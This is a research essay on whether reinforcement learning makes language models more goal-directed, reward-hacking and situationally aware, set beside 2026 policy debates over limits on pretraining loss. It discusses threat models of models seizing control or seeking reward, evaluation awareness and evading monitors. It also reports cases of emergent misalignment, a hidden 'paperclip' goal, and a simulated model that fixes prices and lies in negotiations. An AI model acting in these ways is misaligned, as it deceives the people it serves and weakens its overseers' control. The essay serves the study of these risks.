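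The calculation also shows two limits on the claim that more RL means more goal pursuit. First, if a habit makes no difference to success, $a$ equals $b$ and the habit stays at 10% however long training lasts. A large amount of RL on single-turn mathematics problems might therefore do little for persistence across hundreds of turns. Second, once the habit appears in nearly every attempt, further training can't add much, so the effect of RL should flatten out, much as the pass rates did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. A model that has half of its training compute devoted to RL need not, then, be five times as goal-directed as one that has a tenth.

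**The habits carry over.** Training could produce a general tendency to pursue goals, or thousands of separate routines, each tied to one kind of task. Those who hold the view can point to the variety of training tasks as a reason to expect the general tendency. A routine for fixing Python imports helps in only some programming tasks, while a general habit of trying again helps in nearly all tasks, so training strengthens it far more often. Anthropic, for example, has thousands of RL training environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

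An experiment on a small game-playing agent gives some support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues used RL to train an agent on a platform game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin. It could still navigate the level, but toward a destination the designers hadn't intended. The experiment is limited as evidence about language models because the agent was still playing the same game, and its network had started from random weights instead of a pretrained language model.

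Thousands of environments can also have a lot in common. Most give the model a clearly stated task, some tools and a check at the end. A model might learn to pursue goals persistently in situations like that and remain fairly passive in an open-ended conversation. The assumption that behavior learned in training carries over to other situations is the weakest step in the argument, and we can't settle it by reasoning about the training objective.

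### Turner's objection

*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the assumption, found in some versions of the argument, that a model trained on reward will come to want reward. In the RL methods used for language models, reward is a number that determines how the weights change. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and the process doesn't require the model to represent the number or care about it.

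Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the thoughts that were active at the time, which were about rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself, but it has no obvious reason to. Its training built up motives about rubbish, and pressing the button would serve none of them. Training would have made the button attractive only if the robot had already pressed it, or had at least been thinking about it when rewards arrived.

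This is a strong objection to the idea that RL automatically produces reward-seekers, and it weakens the scenario in which an agent seizes its own reward mechanism. It weakens the five steps much less, because they don't assume that the agent wants reward. If persistence helps the robot get rubbish into bins, training will make the robot persistent at that task. Cotra's essay already included a similar reply, that a very capable model might still seize control if it had picked up some other ambitious goal during training, because control would serve that goal too.

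Turner's account still leaves a difficulty for the view. If training builds many motives, each active in particular circumstances, a model may be persistent in some kinds of task and ineffective in others, rather than having one strong drive. The view therefore again depends on whether the habits carry over from one kind of task to another.

The robot had to discover the button, but a language model has already read about reward, graders and training runs during pretraining, so it can think about them from the start of RL. If thinking about what the grader will check helps an attempt succeed, RL makes the model more likely to think about it again. The LessWrong post *anthropic has some alignment problems* makes a similar argument. It predicts that current RL training will converge on evaluation awareness and reward-seeking, partly because paying attention to the reward helps a model find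 the *intended* solution quickly, even where cheating is impossible.

The post also mentions opposing forces. Developers train models on examples of good behaviour and use RL to reward it. Most people shrink from the idea of stimulating their own reward circuits directly, even though it would presumably feel good, and this gives some reason for hope. The post leaves open how well RL from human feedback can produce the same reluctance in a model, and whether other parts of training would later erode it.

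### The dispute over limits on pretraining

This question became part of a policy debate in late 2026. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress or predict a very large body of data. On this view, policy should track progress in prediction and perhaps limit it.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The limits would use perplexity along with other measurements. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so limiting one also limits the other. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The passage's example of a milestone is developing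 a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It also predicts further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

OpenAI's models may soon reach that range. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. At the pace of METR's fitted line, OpenAI's models would enter the range about five months after Astra's release and reach the bottom of it about a month and a half later. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's next internal model is already further along.

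Pachocki also predicts more evaluation awareness and "training awareness" as loss falls. On the outcome-selection view, heavy RL should increase both even if loss doesn't change. The two predictions are compatible, but the first would lead a regulator to monitor loss and the second to monitor the amount of RL.

The measure also has a practical problem, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. A common limit that ignored this difference would stop the second model first, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to dislike such a limit.

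Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the disclosure and agreed that companies need shared measures to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. But he listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. As 凤凰网 reports them, the first is that loss doesn't capture progress from RL, so a limit could stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Third, a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards RL, which might carry a greater risk of misalignment.

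That last drawback combines two claims. The one about incentives is easy to accept, since OpenAI had already used far more RL for o3 than for o1 while its pretraining loss hardly changed. If a company that splits its training compute equally between pretraining and RL freezes pretraining and increases RL compute tenfold, RL's share rises from 50% to 91%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another incentive from Anthropic's reply: companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

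The safety claim is much more tentative. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks relying on RL may increase the risk that models behave in ways people don't intend. The supporting evidence is that flawed training environments helped trigger some recent incidents. This is evidence about badly designed rewards, and doesn't settle whether a larger amount of well-designed RL would cause the same trouble. Kaplan also describes RL as the stage that teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A company could therefore raise its RL compute share by doing more safety training, and no one could tell that from the share alone.

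Kaplan would instead track several measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan considers these measures compatible with a proposal from Dario Amodei. Under that proposal, a company would wait for a period after training a new model before developing stronger AI with internal models that could advance the frontier.

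### A loophole or a hazard

Two days before Anthropic's reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had assessed Pachocki's idea more favorably in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They examined a simple version, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judged it good but less good than other proposals for slowing AI development.

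Larsen and colleagues shared the worry about gaming and gave a deliberately silly example. A company could build a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on test text containing a Z, because it would assign that letter zero probability. An auditor would catch this, but subtler tricks are possible. Sometimes it may be unclear whether a change is a trick, since a company might have good reasons to adopt a different training objective or a new way of splitting text into tokens. They would want technical auditors to inspect the training methods and data, and possibly to train the model further to draw out hidden abilities. They note that Pachocki didn't specify who would judge compliance.

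Another problem is what they call overhang, in which researchers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from fully using. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up very quickly. Pachocki's proposal would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capabilities, because companies could keep improving their models through post-training.

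That freedom is also a weakness of the proposal. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That system could then most likely build more capable AI despite the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would have to limit more than perplexity. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as one of four challenges for the proposal, and Mowshowitz likewise thinks perplexity misses "at least half the picture".

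Larsen and colleagues think this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. A first standard could make it easier to add limits on post-training later, and they think this benefit probably outweighs the risk of crowding out something better. Cotra's position was similar. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra calling perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes, which is consistent with the 2022 essay as long as perplexity isn't the only metric.

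They treat RL as a way for capability to keep growing. Kaplan worries that capability from RL may be worse than the same amount of capability from pretraining. If the source makes no difference, a limit on pretraining slows progress somewhat and leaves a gap for later rules to fill. If capability from RL comes with more misalignment, the same limit could slow progress but make models more dangerous at each level of capability. Whether that would be a good trade depends on the size of both effects, and nobody in the exchange estimated how much more dangerous the models would be.

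### What the view predicts

Because RL also raises capability, the useful comparison is between two equally capable models, one trained from a strong base model with light RL and the other from a weaker base model with heavy RL. If the outcome-selection view is right, the second model should score higher on all three behaviours.

A model trained with more RL should be more goal-directed, because RL rewarded it for making full use of its abilities. It should hack rewards more often, because training favoured whatever raised the score, whether or not the method was intended. The prediction that it will be more situationally aware also assumes that knowing how a task is scored helps a model do well on it. Cotra's training game depends on the same assumption, which is plausible where graders have exploitable habits and less plausible where a program checks a single known answer.

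If this view is right, the differences should also be clearest when the RL consists of long, varied tasks, and the gains should shrink once the habits are well established. If general capability explains everything, the two models should score about the same. It is also possible that the model with heavy RL would persist more and hack more on tasks like those in its training, but be no more goal-directed on unfamiliar ones. That would mean selection had worked as the argument describes, but the habits had not carried over.

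## The case that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what pretraining supplied

RL can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. In the outcome-selection argument, this is a limit on what training can find. Other researchers think it is the main fact about RL. On their view, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities and patterns of behaviour, and RL makes the ones that earn reward more likely. How agentic the finished model is would then depend on the base model and on which characters developers bring out from the many it can imitate. RL's share of the compute would be a poor guide to how agentic the model is, because a small amount of RL may be enough to make a behaviour common, while even a large amount can't add one that the base model lacks.

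### Counting successes over many attempts

Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k independent attempts, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark. On a problem that a model solves 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. Pass@1 therefore measures what a model usually does, while pass@k at a large k comes closer to measuring what it can do at all.

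Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

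| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL made a single attempt at a training problem more than four times as likely to succeed, but with 256 attempts the base model solved slightly more problems than the RL-trained model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the two nearly tied, with 96.2% for the base model and 95.4% after 450 steps of RL. The same base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and a version that another team had trained with RL solved 19, all among those 23.

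Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same trend, and a program can rarely pass a full test suite by luck.

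Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 made a Qwen model clearly better than its base model at every k. By imitating a stronger teacher's solutions, the smaller model could learn ways of reasoning that did not appear in its own attempts.

### Longer training and longer tasks

The 450 steps in the table are few beside R1-Zero's 10,400, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL, or RL on tasks with many turns, would give a different result. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic problems. The procedure penalized drift from a reference copy of the model but periodically replaced that copy with a newer one, so the model could keep changing. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got, and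 the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment doesn't isolate what RL can add to an ordinary base model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what it learned. Because the new reasoning comes from the teacher, these gains are only weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, who had already found that teachers can add new reasoning.

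Results on agent tasks are stronger evidence against this view. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies the number of attempts and the number of turns a model may take in each attempt. On tasks that require combining several uses of a tool, RL let models solve problems that the base model did not, mostly by improving how they reasoned about retrieved information. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise found that the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew.

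On long tasks, a small improvement in each turn can produce successes that practical tests of the base model would almost never find. Suppose a base model gets each turn of a 200-turn task right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes the task about once in 28,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost never reveal a success. If RL raises the rate to 99% per turn, the model succeeds 13% of the time, even though RL has only made correct turns, which were already common, slightly more common. Whether that is a new ability or an old one brought out is partly a matter of definition, but the gain matters for agency either way, because long tasks are where persistence shows.

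### Chess models and the two stages together

Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and RL together, which none of these experiments did. They used chess, where small models can learn something useful and a program can judge every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. A model scored 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The RL runs covered 36 combinations, with four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining.

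The results fit a formula that combines the two stages:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{RL}}{C_{ref}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is pass@1 on medium-difficulty puzzles, $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{RL}$ is the RL compute. $C_{ref}$ is fixed at 10^20 FLOPs. The first term, $f(L)$, is the model's success rate after that much RL, and $g(N,T)$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If $f$ is 30% and $g$ is 5 points, a model succeeds 25% of the time after 10^19 FLOPs of RL and 30% after 10^20. This log-linear law approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, so it fails once gains level off.

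Pretraining loss predicted performance after RL very well. At the reference amount of RL, the models' ranking by loss almost matched their ranking by success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in absolute value. Ten times as many pretraining tokens also added about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points.

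This supports the idea that RL builds on what pretraining supplied, but RL compute still matters. The formula includes a term for it, and pass@1 kept rising with more RL. The best share for RL also grew with the compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share at the best available split rose from 5% to 32%. At small budgets, extra pretraining helped more because RL had too little to build on. At larger budgets, pretraining brought diminishing returns, so giving RL a larger share worked better. The fitted law gives a similar trend across model sizes, with RL's share rising from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

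Pass@16, by contrast, stayed nearly flat during RL for all but the smallest model, and extra pretraining often raised it more than RL did. This agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues tracked the probability of individual moves in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. Sharpening the model's existing preferences everywhere accounted for only about 17% of the change after 750 steps.

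The discoveries on hard puzzles challenge the elicitation view less than they may seem to. Shen and colleagues describe these moves as nearly absent before RL, but a move with a 4% probability would appear at least once in 100 attempts 98% of the time. They also compare against the fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show how rare the moves were in the base model. It does show that RL can turn an unlikely move into one of the model's most likely ones.

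Chess is a limited stand-in for frontier models. The chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens, need no knowledge of the world, and are graded exactly against a single solution. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as predictions for language models. Their RL runs reached about 10^20 FLOPs, a millionth of the compute of the largest training runs. Even within chess, when they fitted the law without the largest size and then predicted that size, the typical error rose to nearly 5 percentage points, about three times the error for the other sizes.

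They repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints that had seen between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Again, checkpoints with lower loss did better after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This makes it more likely that a better base model also gains more from RL in language. The language experiment didn't test the best RL share or the split between easy and hard problems, because the model size was fixed and the only score was pass@1. Both experiments measured capability, at chess or mathematics, and neither measured how persistently a model pursues a goal.

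### How far RL moves a model

If RL mainly brings out existing behaviour, it might leave most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models before and after RL or related preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights stayed the same, and the figure for R1-Zero was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In two cases, retraining only the weights that had changed produced a model nearly identical to the fully trained one.

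Much of this came from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that drops any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 therefore stays the same unless an update changes it by at least about 0.00008, and RL normally makes much smaller updates. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a more precise format. The models performed just as well, and training no longer left weights unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also attributes the effect to rounding combined with RL's low learning rates.

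RL may still favour some weights over others, even if rounding exaggerates the effect. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that RL tends to avoid the weights most important to the main structure of each layer, and argues that low precision makes this bias more visible without causing it. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that RL changes more and more weights as training continues, so results from short runs may not hold for heavy RL. The share of weights changed is also a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, since even the 14% that changed in R1-Zero amounts to about 94 billion weights.

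A model's outputs are better evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with RL in some runs and supervised fine-tuning in others. When both kinds of model did equally well on the new task, the RL-trained ones kept much more of their earlier ability. Their output probabilities also differed less from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. The RL runs had no penalty for drifting, so the models stayed close to the starting model because they learned from their own attempts.

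They also proved, for a simplified setting, that RL with a right-or-wrong score ends at the policy closest to the base model among those that always succeed. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 6% of the time, by B 3% and by C 1%, and fails in the other 90%. After RL, it uses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, the same proportions that pretraining gave them. If A is how a careful person would do it and C is a ruthless shortcut, this idealised RL doesn't favour C over A.

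In practice, though, one successful method can crowd out the others under GRPO, and a score that rewards speed or partial success would shift the proportions among methods. It is also uncertain how well closeness to the original model predicts whether old abilities are preserved. Shenfeld and colleagues found a fairly strong relationship, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and tasks.

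### Bits of information

Ord argues that RL yields little information for its compute, which is another reason to expect it to add little to what pretraining supplied. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) quantifies this. Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits of new information late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text. In RL, a right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a hundred times less for an agent task of a million tokens. The score provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it provides about 0.47 bits on average.

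By this count, the scores for R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts contained less than one megabyte of information. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining offered about 5.5 terabytes, at 3 bits for each of its 14.8 trillion tokens. The RL run used far less computation, but if rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, pretraining still offered around 40,000 times as much information per FLOP.

Ord points out that these are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that some information is much more useful than the rest. Whether software works, for example, matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers may also be able to score partial success. Ord guesses that RL produces deep skill in the areas it targets but little breadth, as with DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. If persistence follows the same pattern, a model that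 learned to persist at software repairs would not do so everywhere, which would undermine the weakest step of the outcome-selection argument.

But having little information to learn from limits new knowledge much more than it limits changes of habit. Picking one persona out of a thousand takes only about ten bits, so a megabyte is more than enough to make a model stubborn, though too little to teach it medicine.

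### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the elicitation idea to a model's character. A base model learns to imitate many characters by learning to predict what people write. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, name this idea and collect the evidence for it, but don't claim it as their own.

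The account predicts that rewarding or imitating an answer makes the Assistant more like whoever would give that answer. This would explain why models that learned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, since someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably not a decent person. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions.

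The models' internals also provide evidence. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. In another experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, and the model completed the thought by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded that goal, but it is common in stories about AI taking over the world.

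Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. They are unsure whether all of a model's agency belongs to the Assistant character. The underlying model might be a neutral simulator, or it might have its own goals and only play the Assistant. It might also have learned a simple mechanism that switches between characters to please users. Outside the chat format, trained models mostly continue text as base models do, which is evidence against hidden goals. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a *user's* message about a coin flip. When heads led to a task it preferred, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

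RL from random weights has produced superhuman chess and Go players with no human character to draw on, so RL can build agency from scratch. Marks and colleagues therefore expect the elicitation argument to weaken as post-training grows. They had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly, though they did not measure this. A comment on *the persona selection model*, a LessWrong discussion of the idea, raises the same issue by citing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which training for agency starts to have significant effects as its compute overtakes pretraining's. Under the persona account, RL's share of compute could matter at high levels, but the account gives no threshold.

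### Rare behaviour can become common

Pass@k at a large k measures what a model can do, but goal-directedness and the inclination to exploit a flawed test are propensities. Even if the elicitation view is entirely right about capability, RL could still make a model much more agentic, because changing how often existing behaviours occur changes the model's propensities.

Suppose a base model keeps working past repeated failures in one attempt out of 1,000, and only those attempts solve a certain task. Of the policies that always succeed, the one closest to the base model persists every time. Pass@k with k = 5,000 would show almost no gain, since 5,000 attempts by the base model would almost certainly include a persistent one. But a user who sees one attempt from each model would almost always see the base model give up and the trained model persist. Likewise, if only attempts that cheat score,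 the closest policy that always scores cheats every time. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem preserves the base model's proportions only among successful attempts, so the careful method is kept only where it also succeeds.

Like the outcome-selection argument, this view implies that extra RL adds little once a behaviour appears in almost every attempt. Differences between base models and between the characters developers select should then matter more than differences in RL budgets.

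Pretraining also supplies characters who behave badly. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. People have long done both, and pretraining data includes many accounts of it.

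## The case that what is rewarded matters more than how much

If RL mainly changes how often a model does things it could already do, its effect depends on which of those things earn reward. On one view, this matters more than the amount of RL compute. RL reinforces whatever behaviour accompanies reward in the training environments, including habits that nobody meant to reward, and the amount of compute determines by how much. Heavy RL could then produce a model that cheats to finish a task or one that stops to ask the user a question, and nobody could tell which from the RL compute share.

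The outcome-selection argument relies on the same mechanism, but also relies on the claim that almost all long tasks push a model towards persistence and planning. The two sides disagree about how uniform that push is and how easily developers can change it.

### The Price equation

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Adil Soubki, Elizabeth Tan and Miles Cranmer of the University of Cambridge give the mechanism an exact form. Let $s_t(x,a)$ be the score for some trait in an output $a$ to a prompt $x$ at training step $t$. The score might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait is

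$$T_t = \sum_{x,a} \Pr\nolimits_t(x,a)\, s_t(x,a)$$

Let $\omega_t = \Pr_{t+1}(x,a)/\Pr_t(x,a)$ be the factor by which an update changes each probability, so an output that becomes 10% more likely has $\omega_t = 1.1$. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of $\omega_t$ under the old probabilities is 1, provided the update doesn't make any previously impossible output possible.

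The new average level of the trait is the old population of outputs reweighted by $\omega_t$. With $E$ for an average under the old probabilities and $\Delta s_t$ for any change in an output's own score, the change in the trait is

$$\Delta T_t = E[\omega_t s_{t+1}] - E[s_t] = E[\omega_t s_t] - E[s_t] + E[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

Because $E[\omega_t] = 1$, one can write $E[s_t]$ as $E[\omega_t]E[s_t]$. The first two terms are then a covariance:

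$$\Delta T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + E[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. The covariance term represents selection. The other term, transmission, is zero for any trait that depends only on the output text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission can matter for traits inside the model, because the same text may produce different internal activity after an update.

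Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for cases where selection makes a trait more or less common even though the reward function doesn't target it. They compare it to what happened to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

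The equation is an identity that holds for every change in probabilities, including those from supervised fine-tuning, and it has no term for reward. Drawing a conclusion about rewards also requires assuming that updates make outputs like the rewarded ones more probable. This is only roughly true for a neural network, because a weight change that favours one answer also affects answers to prompts that weren't in training.

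### A shortcut under different rewards

Suppose 20% of rollouts use some shortcut. Rollouts with the shortcut earn reward 60% of the time, and rollouts without it earn reward 40% of the time. Each update multiplies the probability of rewarded rollouts by 1.5, leaves the rest unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add to 1.

The average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3 for shortcut rollouts and 1.2 for the others. Dividing by the overall average of 1.22 gives an average $\omega$ of about 1.066 with the shortcut and 0.984 without it. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two averages, where $p$ is the fraction of rollouts with the trait. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.082, or about 0.013, so the first update raises the shortcut from 20% of rollouts to 21.3%.

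The odds that a rollout uses the shortcut start at 0.25 and grow by a factor of 1.3/1.2 with each update. After 20 updates they reach about 1.24, so 55% of rollouts use the shortcut. Swapping the two reward rates makes the odds shrink by the same factor instead, and after 20 updates only about 5% of rollouts use the shortcut.

| Updates | Shortcut earns reward more often (60% against 40%) | Equally often | Less often (40% against 60%) |
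|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 55% | 20% | 5% |
| 40 | 86% | 20% | 1% |

Within each row, all three cases get the same amount of training. Increasing training from 20 updates to 40 makes the shortcut more common in one environment and less common in another.

The example assumes constant reward rates, as if developers kept supplying harder tasks while the model improved. If they reused the same tasks until nearly every rollout succeeded, use of the shortcut would level off at 27%, its share of successful rollouts at the start. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem gives the same figure. So even the size of the change depends on the supply of tasks as well as on compute.

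### Tests on small models

Soubki and colleagues first used 2,000 GRPO updates to train a lookup table of probabilities for 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning reward, and some actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common during training when it tended to occur with high quality, and rarer when it tended to occur with low quality. The table is small enough to calculate every term of the Price equation exactly, and the equation reproduced these changes, as it had to because it is an identity.

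Soubki and colleagues then used GRPO-style training on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Except in a control group, each prompt included another person's suggestion of one of the four options. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates of 16 questions, with eight answers per question, and they repeated each condition three times.

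The model answered 512 questions twice, with a different *wrong* suggestion each time, to test whether it had learned to follow suggestions. The test counted how often its answer changed with the suggestion. After training with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, the effect was close to zero. In one of three runs at 50%, and in two of three at each of 75% and 90%, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion. The Price estimate, averaged over the runs in each condition, came within 0.016 of the measured change.

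These results support the view, although runs with the same rewards and compute sometimes ended with opposite habits. Following suggestions wasn't the best strategy available, since the control model learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly by doing the arithmetic. GRPO may have helped the habit persist. The model received the same suggestion for all eight of its answers to a question, so once it always follows suggestions, the answers are all right or all wrong and the update provides no learning signal. What a model happens to try early in training can matter, even when another strategy would earn more reward in the long run.

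Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during 20 updates on grade-school mathematics. They froze the part of the network in which they measured the features to keep the transmission term at zero. Features initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally weakened. Both kinds mostly levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. If harmful traits behaved the same way, they would grow mostly early in RL, and a larger budget would improve skill without strengthening them much further.

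### From accounting to forecasting

The Price equation accounts for a change after measuring it and doesn't predict the next one. The Beam team at Reflection, a company that released an open-weight model called Beam in November 2026, tried to predict what RL would do before running it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

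Here $\pi$ is the fraction of rollouts that show a behaviour, and $L$ is the logarithm of its odds. The behaviour's advantage, $g$, is how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group of rollouts. The constant $\kappa\eta$ depends on the training recipe, and $t$ counts training steps. A behaviour becomes more common if $g$ is positive, becomes rarer if $g$ is negative, and stays as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning if $g$ is near zero.

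How common a behaviour is at the start also affects how fast RL changes it. With the same advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour found in 20% of rollouts change about 16 times as fast as those of a behaviour found in 1%. This is consistent with the elicitation view that the starting model largely determines what RL can achieve. But Reflection AI also reports that the frequency of behaviours relevant to alignment can change dramatically during RL.

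The team measured $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before RL began, fitted the constant on a single completed run, and reused it elsewhere. A version of the equation for reward predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 post-training runs, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. Forecasts based only on the best score the model could reach over many attempts had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular unwanted behaviours would become more or less common under different reward functions.

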